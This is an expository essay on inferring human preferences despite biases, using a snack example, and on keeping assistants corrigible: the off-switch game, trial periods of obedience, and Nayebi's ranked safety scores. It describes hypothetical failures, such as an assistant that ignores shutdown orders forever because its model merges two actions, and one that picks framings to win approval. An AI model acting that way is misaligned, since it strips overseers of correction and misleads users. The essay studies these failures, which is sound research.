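When an interviewer raised the theorem on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell used the chess champion Garry Kasparov as an example. Kasparov beamed when he won and was angry with himself when he lost. It is logically possible that he wanted to lose every game, but chose his moves so badly that he kept winning and showed his feelings so badly that he looked delighted. Russell connects this to an old idea in philosophy, Donald Davidson's "radical interpretation", and says that taking such stories seriously makes the word "preference" meaningless. If someone resigns every time he could checkmate in one move, it makes no sense to say that he wants to win.

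Russell proposes to start with easy decisions. If people repeatedly choose a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal, an observer can infer that they prefer the bill. This relies on an assumption he calls "minimal rationality", that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. From there, the observer can work towards harder decisions, where mistakes are more likely. Russell didn't think that he and Armstrong radically disagreed, and said the possibility of perverse interpretations doesn't worry him, because people infer one another's preferences reasonably well all the time.

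This is a good answer to the bottom two rows of the table, though it rests on a definition rather than evidence. A woman who tends to pick whatever looks worse might take the $1,000 because she prefers coal, but under this answer that doesn't count as preferring coal. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, meaning one about what people want, or what counts as roughly rational, that no observation can establish. They also think people must share such assumptions, because people often agree in their judgments of each other's irrationality. Both sides therefore accept that an assistant needs some such assumption, but they disagree about how much it must include.

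Minimal rationality can also settle cases where the reversed reward function isn't absurd. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house that only a very unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want the money and be going by the odds, or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have decided from his manner that he holds the unlikely hand. Both explanations fit her call, but they imply exactly opposite rewards. An observer could tell which is right by watching her play when she can see Bob's cards, because it is then obvious which move serves each goal. An observer could also look inside her brain to see whether her estimate comes from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, if anyone could identify which part represents which.

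The snack case is different. Deciding whether to have a snack takes no more calculation than choosing between coal and a $1,000 bill. Under minimal rationality, her evening choice shows that she wants the snack, but her morning choice shows that she doesn't. The assumption removes the two strange rows of the table and leaves the two sensible ones, which differ on whether the snack is good for her.

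Russell takes a side in a similar case in *Human Compatible*. A woman says she would like her preferences to change so that she wants cake less. He replies that she already prefers a future with less cake, and that she really wants a mind that acts on that preference more reliably. This favours the morning self, and many people would agree. But elsewhere in the same chapter Russell is uneasy about policies that steer everyone towards "longer, healthier" lives, because they assume on other people's behalf what a better life is.

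He also co-wrote *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), which studies how an observer can use a person's yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty to learn how she weighs one kind of mistake against the other. For example, if a doctor treats patients only when their risk of an illness is above 20%, she regards a missed illness as four times as bad as a needless treatment. Uncertain cases are the informative ones, because her decisions would show almost nothing about this weighting if every patient's risk were close to 0 or 100%. The paper proves that uncertainty can allow exact identification of a person's preferences even if she isn't an optimal decision-maker. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, such a result must limit the ways in which she can fall short of optimal. If the doctor thinks a risk is 20% whenever it is really 10%, an observer who knows the real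 figures and assumes she does too will conclude that she regards a missed illness as nine times as bad as a needless treatment, rather than four.

### A list of possible people

Researchers have built several methods for learning errors and values together, and each avoids the theorem's conclusion by adding assumptions. Some of these are factual, such as the assumption that the walker on the cliff path thinks a fall is 5% likely, which offering her a few bets would largely settle. Others are normative, such as the assumption that the snacker's evening self is the one making the mistake.

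The method of Evans and colleagues starts with a set of possible people, each with preferences among restaurants, beliefs about which ones are open, a level of noise, and a way of discounting the future (none, naive or sophisticated). The observer initially treats every setting within certain limits as equally likely, then uses the routes a person walks to calculate the probability of each combination. A restaurant, like the snack, has one payoff on arrival and another later.

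From the three trips, two to the doughnut shop and one to the vegetarian café, the method infers a 59% probability that the walker prefers the café. The probability is higher if the observer initially assumes that very noisy behaviour is unlikely. The walker is hypothetical and has no true preference to check against, so Evans and colleagues compared the result with what people inferred. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought she preferred the café. They call this a majority, but the margin of error is 7 points, so it is also consistent with an even split.

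Two other experiments provide stronger evidence. In one, 120 people who had already seen the walker go to the café twice rated temptation as the best explanation for a trip that ended at the doughnut shop. In the other, people without that background explained single trips in their own words and mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The method ranked the same three explanations highest.

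The method rests on a factual assumption, that people discount the future in one of the listed ways, and a normative one in its definition of a preference. The café counts as preferred if its total payoff is higher with nothing discounted, so the long-run view takes priority by definition. On the snack data, the method would imply that the snack is bad for her, because the list includes people who discount the future but nobody who forgets what hunger is like. Comparing the method's results with other people's judgments is also a limited test, since agreement can only show that both rest on the same normative assumptions. Evans and colleagues name finding a better test as a priority.

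### What she thinks the buttons do

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) handle false beliefs with a method that needs fewer contested assumptions. They assume that a person acts nearly optimally for the world as she imagines it. The observer first watches her on tasks where it knows what she wants, and infers how she thinks the world works. It then uses those inferred beliefs to work out what she wants on new tasks.

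The method would help with the walker, who thinks a fall from the cliff path is 5% likely when it is 30% likely. Suppose that for part of the year the path has a rope, so that if she slips she only loses her water bottle and fails to reach the hut, and the observer knows she values that outcome at −4. With the rope, at a noise level of 2, she takes the cliff path on 93.4% of trips, from which the observer can calculate that she puts the risk at 5%. It can then use that estimate to work out the correct value of a fall, −20, from her choices without the rope. But the result is sensitive to small errors. If she had put the risk at 6%, she would have taken the roped path on 93.0% of trips, and an observer who mistakes 93.4% for 93.0% will put the value of a fall at −15.

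Watching someone do a single task isn't enough to learn her beliefs. If she always steers towards the same target, the observer can explain everything she does by supposing she thinks every button leads there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, and in some experiments they also assume that people only expect results that some available action could really produce. In a simulated grid world, ordinary reward inference failed on a user with badly wrong beliefs, but their method recovered accurate rewards. A rival method that tried to learn beliefs and rewards together, without any tasks whose rewards were given, did better than chance but much worse than theirs, which they connect to Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

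In another experiment, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a spacecraft game. From their crashes, the method inferred that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it does. For each command, an assistant then worked out where the player expected the craft to go and chose the action that would bring it closest to that point. Players crashed significantly less often with the assistant, and their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

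It is less clear whether the method inferred the players' beliefs correctly. The assistance cut the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft may be easier to land whatever the player believes. Reddy and colleagues also point out that players might know the physics but be unable to plan fast enough to use it. The difference hardly matters for helping someone land, but it would matter for teaching them to fly.

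The assumptions here are mostly factual, except for the claim to know what people want in the training tasks. In Lunar Lander, nobody would dispute that players want to land between the flags. But we have no equally uncontroversial task for learning whether the snacker is impatient or a poor forecaster, because what she wants from food is in dispute.

### Learning the planner itself

An assistant that chooses from a list of possible biases can misread a person's values if the list omits the person's actual bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. An assistant that knows only about impatience might conclude that he enjoys writing through the night, and delete his draft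 so that he can do it again. In the simulations from *Human irrationality*, assuming roughly the right type of bias was often good enough, but someone still had to think of that type first.

Shah and colleagues instead tried to learn the planner from data, as a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and produces a plan. To get around the theorem, they assume that a person plans in the same way in similar situations, and also that either the observer knows what she wants in some of the tasks or she is close to optimal. When they assume she is close to optimal, they first train the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjust the planner and the rewards together to fit her behaviour.

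They tested this on 12 simulated people in grid worlds with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. One was optimal, five had a bias such as overconfidence or short-sightedness, and the other six were noisy versions of these. The table gives the share of the best possible reward that an assistant earned by using the inferred rewards, averaged over all 12, and how many of the optimal person's moves each method predicted on new grids:

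| Method | Reward earned | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assume she is optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume she is noisy-rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn both, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn both, with no starting point | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Learning the planner worked better than assuming one, scoring 7 to 10 points higher than a model of noisy rationality. The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. The method that assumed nothing about the person's rationality predicted her behavior best but learned almost nothing about what she wanted.

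Shah and colleagues are unenthusiastic about the gains, because using a neural network as the planner reduces performance. With an exact planning algorithm instead, the assistant earned 98.1% with the optimal person, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. The exact algorithm also did well with biased people if they weren't noisy, reaching 96% for naive discounters without allowing for their bias. In these grids an observer mostly needs to find the best square, and a biased person often reaches it eventually. With noisy people the result reverses. For noisy naive discounters, the exact algorithm earned 48% and the planner learned from known rewards earned 98.5%. Real people are noisy, so the paper's figures support learning more strongly than its conclusion does.

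The assumption that a person plans alike in similar situations is factual. As Shah and colleagues say, it is also strong, because people use different rules of thumb for different tasks. The assumption that she is close to optimal is normative, because it excludes the reversed rewards. This second assumption can't settle the snack case. If an assistant sees as many mornings as evenings, half her choices are wrong whichever self the assistant trusts. If it sees more evenings, the assumption favours the evening self only because that self has made more of the choices.

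### Habits

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) changes the noisy-rational model to allow for consistent mistakes of any kind. In the usual model a person makes mistakes independently at each action, but here she picks a whole policy once and sticks to it. The probability that she picks a given policy rises exponentially with its expected total reward, and rises more steeply the less noisy she is.

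Suppose someone walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is the shortest. Given that she only wants to get to work quickly, the usual model still predicts that she will take B on the fifth day, because it assumes that her past mistakes carry no information about the next one. Laidlaw and Dragan's model uses her earlier choices and predicts A.

The new model was tested on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup together. The noisy-rational model predicted the players' actions no better than chance in any of three kitchens. The new model did nearly as well as one trained to imitate a separate set of human players, even though it had to adapt to each person within a session of under three minutes. Assistants trained with the new model also worked better with a simulated human partner than those trained with the noisy-rational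 model.

In all of this the model was given the reward, soup. Laidlaw and Dragan leave reward inference to future work, and argue that a model which can't explain people's behaviour when the goal is known has no chance of finding the goal when it isn't. Their idea would also change how quickly an assistant in an assistance game becomes confident. With the noisy-rational model, eight snacks in ten evenings favoured a value of +2.5 over −5 by about 7 million to 1. Suppose instead that she chose one habit, from never saying yes to always saying yes, according to its average value per evening, with a noise level of 2. A habit of saying yes 80% of the time then favours +2.5 by only 3.7 to 1, and watching her for another year adds nothing, because she chose the habit only once. The odds would be higher if she had considered many evenings together when choosing the habit, but they would still stop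 growing.

The model still gets the sign wrong because it assumes that good habits are more likely than bad ones, but present bias makes some bad habits likely. The assumption is partly factual, and the results in Overcooked support it. As in Shah and colleagues' work, it becomes normative once the reward is unknown, because it then determines which behaviour counts as good.

### Predicting people better

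Far more data may not be enough to separate people's biases from their values, because a model can predict what people do without learning what they want. An assistant might use a large language model as its model of the human, since it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and can imitate many kinds of people. Russell counts everything people have ever written or filmed as evidence about their preferences. But Armstrong and Mindermann's assistant predicts the person perfectly and still can't tell what she wants, and in Shah and colleagues' grid experiments, the model that predicted behavior best inferred the worst rewards. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day and wishes she could quit, and a model could predict every cigarette without learning that she regrets them.

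Unlike a record of purchases, writing includes people's opinions about their own and other people's mistakes. The smoker may have written that she wants to stop. Under the theorem, that sentence is just one more piece of behaviour, so an assistant that uses it as a guide to her values is assuming that people are mostly right about their own mistakes. This normative assumption is probably better than most, since it leaves the judgment to the person concerned. It works well for the smoker if she says the same thing every day.

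Learning biases together with values works less well where people's opinions conflict even after the facts are clear. Russell describes an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, and on another occasion did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds at 15°C. Most chose to repeat the longer version, although it contained all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. Kahneman's explanation, which describes what this section calls the planner, is that people remember the worst and last moments of an experience and mostly neglect how long it lasted. He called the choice a mistake, but he also wrote that a theory of well-being can't ignore what people want. Russell adds that no law obliges anyone to value an experience by adding up its moments. An assistant that had read all of this would know why people choose the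 longer version, but it would still have to decide which one to offer them.

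## Keeping the assistant unsure of its model of the human

If nobody can be sure of finding the right model of a person, the assistant can at least avoid relying completely on a wrong one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested this at the end of the off-switch paper, calling for assistants whose behaviour is robust to a class of ways the human might make decisions. Hadfield-Menell again called for solutions that can handle variation in the human's strategy in his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

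In his interview on AXRP that year, Hadfield-Menell said that an assistant whose list of things a person might care about is too short can end up "confidently wrong". He thought an assistant should weigh each order on its merits only where the designers have identified what matters, as they roughly have for a self-driving car. Elsewhere, he thought, it should defer, at least for a long initial period. When the host, Daniel Filan, asked whether an assistant could tell an irrational person from one responding to something the assistant can't see, Hadfield-Menell answered that in some cases it can't.

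### Several explanations at once

An assistant can assign probabilities to several models of the human as well as to her possible values. For example, it might consider two explanations for why the woman says yes to a snack on 78% of evenings. She may be noisy-rational, in which case the snack is worth +2.5 to her, or present-biased, in which case it is worth −5. Both explanations predict her choices equally well, so watching more evenings never changes the probability the assistant gives to each.

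Suppose the assistant gives present bias a weight of 20%. It then estimates that ordering the snack is worth 0.8 × 2.5 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. It could instead show her the order in the morning. It expects her to approve 78% of the time if she is noisily rational and 22% of the time if she is present-biased, so asking is worth about 1.33. It therefore asks, and would still ask after a thousand evenings, whereas the assistant with a single model stopped asking within days.

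Her morning answers do separate the two explanations. Each refusal multiplies the odds of present bias by about 3.5, so two refusals in a row raise them from 1:4 to about 3:1, and the assistant stops offering snacks.

This protection fails if the assistant starts with a weight on present bias below about one in eight. It then orders without asking, and the evenings never correct it. Even if the weight starts at 20%, a single approval on the first morning lowers it to 7%, and the assistant stops asking. If the assistant considers only each day's gain, a present-biased woman has about a 27% chance of ending up with one that orders snacks permanently. An assistant that valued what it might learn from later answers would ask for longer.

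Lasting doubt also doesn't guarantee deference. In the last section, a woman who fails to imagine her evening hunger behaved exactly like the present-biased one, although the snack is worth +2.5 to her. If only these two explanations remain, the assistant expects a refusal on 78% of mornings under either one, so her answers never resolve its doubt. If it puts 80% probability on poor forecasting, it orders the snack even though she usually refuses.

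Averaging over the models is only one way to use them. This table gives the snack's average payoff to her under each explanation:

| What the assistant does | Noisy-rational | Present-biased | Poor forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the snack | 2.5 | −5 | 2.5 |
| Asks in the morning | 1.9 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An assistant that prepares for the worst case does nothing, because every other choice could leave her worse off. An assistant that minimises the most she could lose compared with the best choice asks her. Asking falls short of the best choice by at most 1.9, while doing nothing can fall short by up to 2.5 and ordering by up to 5. Both rules protect her without needing a weight for each model, but only the second makes the assistant useful to her.

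Hadfield-Menell found a practical problem with worst-case planning while working on a related method for interpreting reward functions that designers write. Behaviour reveals a reward function only up to an added constant, so his system's candidate rewards contained arbitrary constants, and the "worst" candidate was often just the one with the lowest constant. He fixed this by requiring all the candidates to assign the same reward to one chosen situation, and that choice determined how the system would behave when it was very unsure. In the off-switch game, switching off has this role because its value is fixed at 0. Someone still has to decide that doing nothing is safe, which is reasonable when the system is choosing snacks but not when it is driving a car on a motorway.

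### What doubt costs

Extra doubt makes an assistant less useful, as the off-switch paper's simulations showed. If the woman is noisy-rational and benefits from the snack, ordering gives her 2.5 and asking gives her 1.9, because she cancels about one order in five by mistake. That loss of 0.6 is modest compared with the loss of 5 that asking guards against. Doubt reduces usefulness more when the assistant has to choose what to propose. An assistant with ten possible dinners and no idea what she likes will usually ask about the wrong one, so she can reject its proposal but gets little help from it.

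Maintaining uncertainty over enough models of the human is also computationally hard. In 2021, Hadfield-Menell thought that the inference methods of the time could not track the kinds of uncertainty an advanced system would need. Carey argues that a system whose corrigibility depends on uncertainty would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Designers would have to use approximations, and an approximation that leaves out the woman's real bias brings back the original problem.

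### Fitting the noise level

A simpler approach is to keep the noisy-rational model but measure how noisy the person is. Ghosal and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds with a thousand candidate reward functions. They gave a simulated person known rewards to pursue and chose the noise level that best explained her behaviour. They then used that level to infer an unknown reward from five new demonstrations. They compared the results with those of an observer that assumed a noise level of 1 and another that knew the person's bias exactly.

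Some of the simulated people were short-sighted, discounting the future too heavily, and others were optimists or pessimists. Fitting the noise level improved inference for the short-sighted people but made no difference for the optimists and pessimists. In both cases the observer that knew the bias often did much better.

When the noisy-rational model was fitted to a short-sighted person, the best-fitting noise level was almost the same whatever reward she was pursuing, so a level measured on one task suited the next. For optimists, it varied with the reward. Strong optimism or pessimism also produced behaviour that the model could not explain well with any reward. An observer could treat that poor fit as a warning that its model of the person is wrong.

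There was no such warning when the human was strongly short-sighted. With a discount factor of 0.1, the noisy-rational model fitted the behaviour closely, but it fitted about equally well under every sampled reward. The fitted observer still did worse than the one that knew the bias, so a good fit doesn't show that the inferred reward is right.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who navigated the grid with deliberately slippery controls and then compared pairs of routes. Fitting the noise level helped with the demonstrations, which the controls made difficult. It didn't hurt with the comparisons, since people answered those almost perfectly. This is encouraging for handling ordinary clumsiness, but the group was small and the study didn't isolate any particular bias.

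The snack example shows how fitting the noise level can help with a directional error. Suppose the assistant knows the true value of two evening treats, one worth +5 to the woman and one worth −5. Both give 10 units of pleasure now, but the good treat causes 5 units of harm later and the bad one causes 15. In the evening she halves the harms and acts as if the treats were worth +7.5 and +2.5, so she accepts the good one 98% of the time and the bad one 78% of the time. She therefore chooses correctly about 60% of the time, and the best-fitting noise level is about 12 instead of 2. At this level, eight snacks in ten evenings favour a value of +2.5 over −5 by only about 7 to 1, instead of 7 million to 1.

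But assuming a high noise level also makes the assistant trust her less at the switch. If it assumes her morning answers are as noisy as her evening choices, it estimates that ordering the snack is worth about 1.6 and asking only 1.0, so it doesn't ask. Assuming too much noise is the safer error in reward inference, as Ghosal and colleagues found, but at the switch it weakens the assistant's incentive to defer.

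The remedy is to fit a separate noise level for each kind of feedback, as they also recommend. In the morning the woman acts on half of each treat's true value, so she is right 78% of the time. The fitted noise level is 4, and her morning answers now count for more than her evening choices. If she says yes on eight evenings out of ten and no on eight mornings out of ten, the assistant favours −5 by about 10 to 1.

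This requires knowing that the second treat is bad for her, which sides with her morning self. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments assume researchers can get a person to adopt a known goal, and that estimating the noise level without this assumption remains an open problem.

### A perfect fit to the wrong value

If the rewards are unknown, checking how well the model fits doesn't reveal a problem with the woman's evening behavior, because a value of +2.5 explains it perfectly, and so does +5 with twice the noise. Pooling her evening and morning behavior doesn't help either, because she then looks indifferent.

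Only comparing mornings with evenings reveals the problem. If the time of day made no difference, a split at least as uneven as eight yeses in ten evenings and two in ten mornings, in either direction, would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But someone has to think to check the time of day, among all the other circumstances that might matter. Even then, the comparison shows only that the model is missing something, not which answer to trust.

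The walker who underestimates the danger of a cliff path gives a clearer signal that the assistant's model is wrong. If the assistant assumes a noise level of 2 and rules out that she enjoys falling, it can predict that she takes the cliff path on at most 82% of trips, but she takes it on 90%. After a hundred trips, that gap is a little over two standard deviations, which is enough to raise suspicion. However, if the assistant can also adjust the noise level, it can fit her choices perfectly by lowering the level to 1.33 and assuming she doesn't mind falling. Fitting the noise level can therefore remove the warning that a poor fit would have given.

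### A trial period of obedience

Milli and colleagues propose that the assistant obey every order for a while and use this period to test its model of the human. They are concerned about missing features, which are things the human cares about that the assistant's reward function can't represent.

Suppose a café sells small, medium and large coffees. An assistant knows only that they differ in size, and it assumes that each extra unit of size is always worth the same amount, positive or negative. It can explain an order for a small or large coffee, but no such reward makes medium the best choice. If the human orders medium because it fits her cup holder, the assistant brings her something else, even on the first day.

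Milli and colleagues prove that an assistant using maximum likelihood obeys a noisy-rational human's first order whenever some reward function it can represent would make that order the best choice (they cap the size of the estimated reward so that the estimate exists). The assistant can use this result as a test. During a trial period, it treats each order as if it were the first and checks whether it would have obeyed. If it would often have disobeyed, its reward function is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise it starts to use its own judgement.

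In Milli and colleagues' simulations, an assistant with this test and a trial period of ten orders did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were. They also suggest a gentler version, in which the assistant obeys at random with a probability that shrinks over time.

The simulated human made only random mistakes, so these results don't show how well the test works when the human is biased. In the snack example, the test detects no problem. The assistant takes a single yes as evidence that the snack has a positive value and a single no as evidence that its value is negative. It therefore finds that it would have obeyed any order she gave, and its model passes all ten times. During the trial she gets the snacks she asks for, and afterwards the assistant orders them without asking.

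Carey objects that the test can also fail with a perfectly rational human. In his example, the human repeatedly chooses a better action over a worse one, but the assistant's model of the world treats the two as a single action, so the assistant predicts her orders perfectly during the trial. When it then begins acting for itself, it carries out that single action by doing the worse one every time. If the better action were shutting down, the assistant could ignore her shutdown orders forever and still believe that its model was accurate.

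A more varied trial would catch some of these failures. Comparing ten mornings with ten evenings would reveal that the snacker is inconsistent. But the assistant can test only the distinctions it already makes, and Carey's example depends on one it doesn't.

### Obedience without inference

All of these methods leave the assistant to work out whether it should let the human stop it. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the computer scientist Aran Nayebi removes that calculation by ranking obedience above the task. His assistant adds up five separate scores, in descending order of weight:

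- It gets +1 for waiting for the human's decision, and −1 for acting or switching itself off without one.
- It loses points for changing the chance that the off switch will work.
- It gets +1 if everything it tells her is true, and −1 otherwise.
- It loses points for actions that change how well it could pursue a range of other goals, which is meant to discourage irreversible steps.
- It gets the value of the task itself.

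The weights are far enough apart that gains on the lower scores can't make up for a loss on the first. Suppose the task is worth between −5 and 5. In the simplest case, weights of 23, 13, 12, 11 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. If the assistant acts without asking, it loses 46 points on the first score. It gains nothing on the second, because waiting leaves the switch working. It can gain at most 24 points for truthfulness, 11 for caution and 10 on the task, or 45 in total. The assistant therefore waits, whatever it believes about the task or the human.

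This is the only proposal in this section under which the assistant still defers despite any directional error, because the human's preferences and reasoning don't affect the first score. Nayebi notes that the assistant also defers whatever the human's error rate, and in the cases where Garber and colleagues found that giving the human more information made an ordinary assistant defer less.

Nayebi proves that an assistant can be corrigible without benefiting the human, and vice versa. His guarantee of benefit assumes that the human always presses the switch when, given what she knows, she should expect the action to be worse than stopping. It also assumes that switching off at the start does no harm on average. In the evening, the snacker doesn't meet the first assumption. If the assistant asks her then, she usually approves a snack that is bad for her. When she does, the assistant has behaved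 as intended, but she would have been better off without it.

The truthfulness score doesn't prevent the assistant from exploiting framing effects either. "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" are both true of the same plan, so an assistant can choose whichever wording wins approval without lowering its score. Nayebi expects the caution score to block true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes, but it doesn't block those that lead to reversible ones.

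He also proves a version for an assistant that learns its scores imperfectly. The probability that it acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step is at most a constant times the size of its errors. With the weights above, the constant is about 2.3, so a combined error of 0.01 allows a failure probability of up to 2.3%. But the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any possible situation, while training usually controls the average error. An unusual situation missing from the training data could therefore break the guarantee.

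The extension to many rounds is much weaker. It requires the gaps between the weights to exceed a threshold that rises with the discount factor. With weights in descending order, this is possible only if the discount factor is below 1/9, which means that the assistant values the next round at less than a ninth of the present one. Few useful assistants would discount the future so steeply. The guarantee of benefit over many rounds is narrower still, because it holds only if the assistant makes no errors and every round in which it behaves safely has the maximum value.

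In the 2025 preprint of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi described the design as implementable and suggested how to measure each score in a language model. For deference, for example, he proposed using the probability that the model assigns to stopping. In the 2026 version, he says the design isn't a ready-made solution for current language models.

The design comes closer than the others to the small, verifiable shutdown module that Carey wanted, because the deference score depends only on which move the assistant makes. But the assistant still has to recognise that move correctly, and the scores for caution and for keeping the switch working depend on its predictions about the world. A mistake like the one in Carey's example, where the assistant confuses two actions, could affect all three scores.

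### What recent algorithms assume about people

Researchers have recently found much faster ways to solve assistance games, but their methods depend on assumptions about how the human will act. The assistant in *AssistanceZero* plans with a neural network that predicts the human's next actions. The guarantee for the 2026 algorithm by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues holds only if the human follows her half of the algorithm.

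Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, assume a human who knows her goal, makes mostly good choices, and picks her moves partly to teach the assistant. Their example, in which a human and a robot take turns stacking blocks, shows why the last assumption is useful. The first two blocks are already stacked, and she wants either a tall L or a squat shape two blocks high. Her only sensible move for the squat shape is to place a block at the side, but for the L she could place it at the side or on top.

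Suppose the robot initially thinks there is an 80% chance she wants the L. If she places a block at the side, a robot that assumes she is just working on the task raises its estimate for the squat shape from 20% to 33%. It still thinks the L is more likely, so it puts the last block on top. If she had placed her block on top instead, the robot would have put the last one at the side. It builds the L either way, so she can't get the squat shape, even though she has made no mistake and the robot understands her choices correctly.

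Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot reasons that someone who wanted the L would have placed her block on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side means she wants the squat shape. They prove that in a certain class of games, the robot can learn the goal from one such move, and that the resulting strategies are optimal for the whole game.

A directional error can turn this advantage into a weakness. Suppose she wants the L but always builds from the base out of habit. The simpler robot would rely on its initial belief and build the L. The robot that expects her to teach would interpret her habit as a message and build the squat shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave out other poor moves, such as placing a block far away, because their model makes these extremely unlikely. They expect a robot that saw one to lose confidence and do nothing. But her habit consists entirely of moves that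 are normal under the model, so the robot would not lose confidence.

In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell found a more extreme form of this trade-off. He studied an assistant that helps a person choose repeatedly among several options while she is still learning which is best. If she uses her choices purely as a code, and the assistant knows the code, together they can learn as well as possible, but the result can be arbitrarily bad if the assistant has the wrong code.

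Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a robot that expects to be taught responds more strongly to what the person does, which helps even when the expectation is inaccurate. Someone who gets the wrong shape can try the other move next time and get a different result, which the simpler robot in their example wouldn't allow. This helps with blocks, where the person sees the mistake immediately and can start again, but it helps the snacker less, because the harm comes later and the snack still looks like a good idea each evening.
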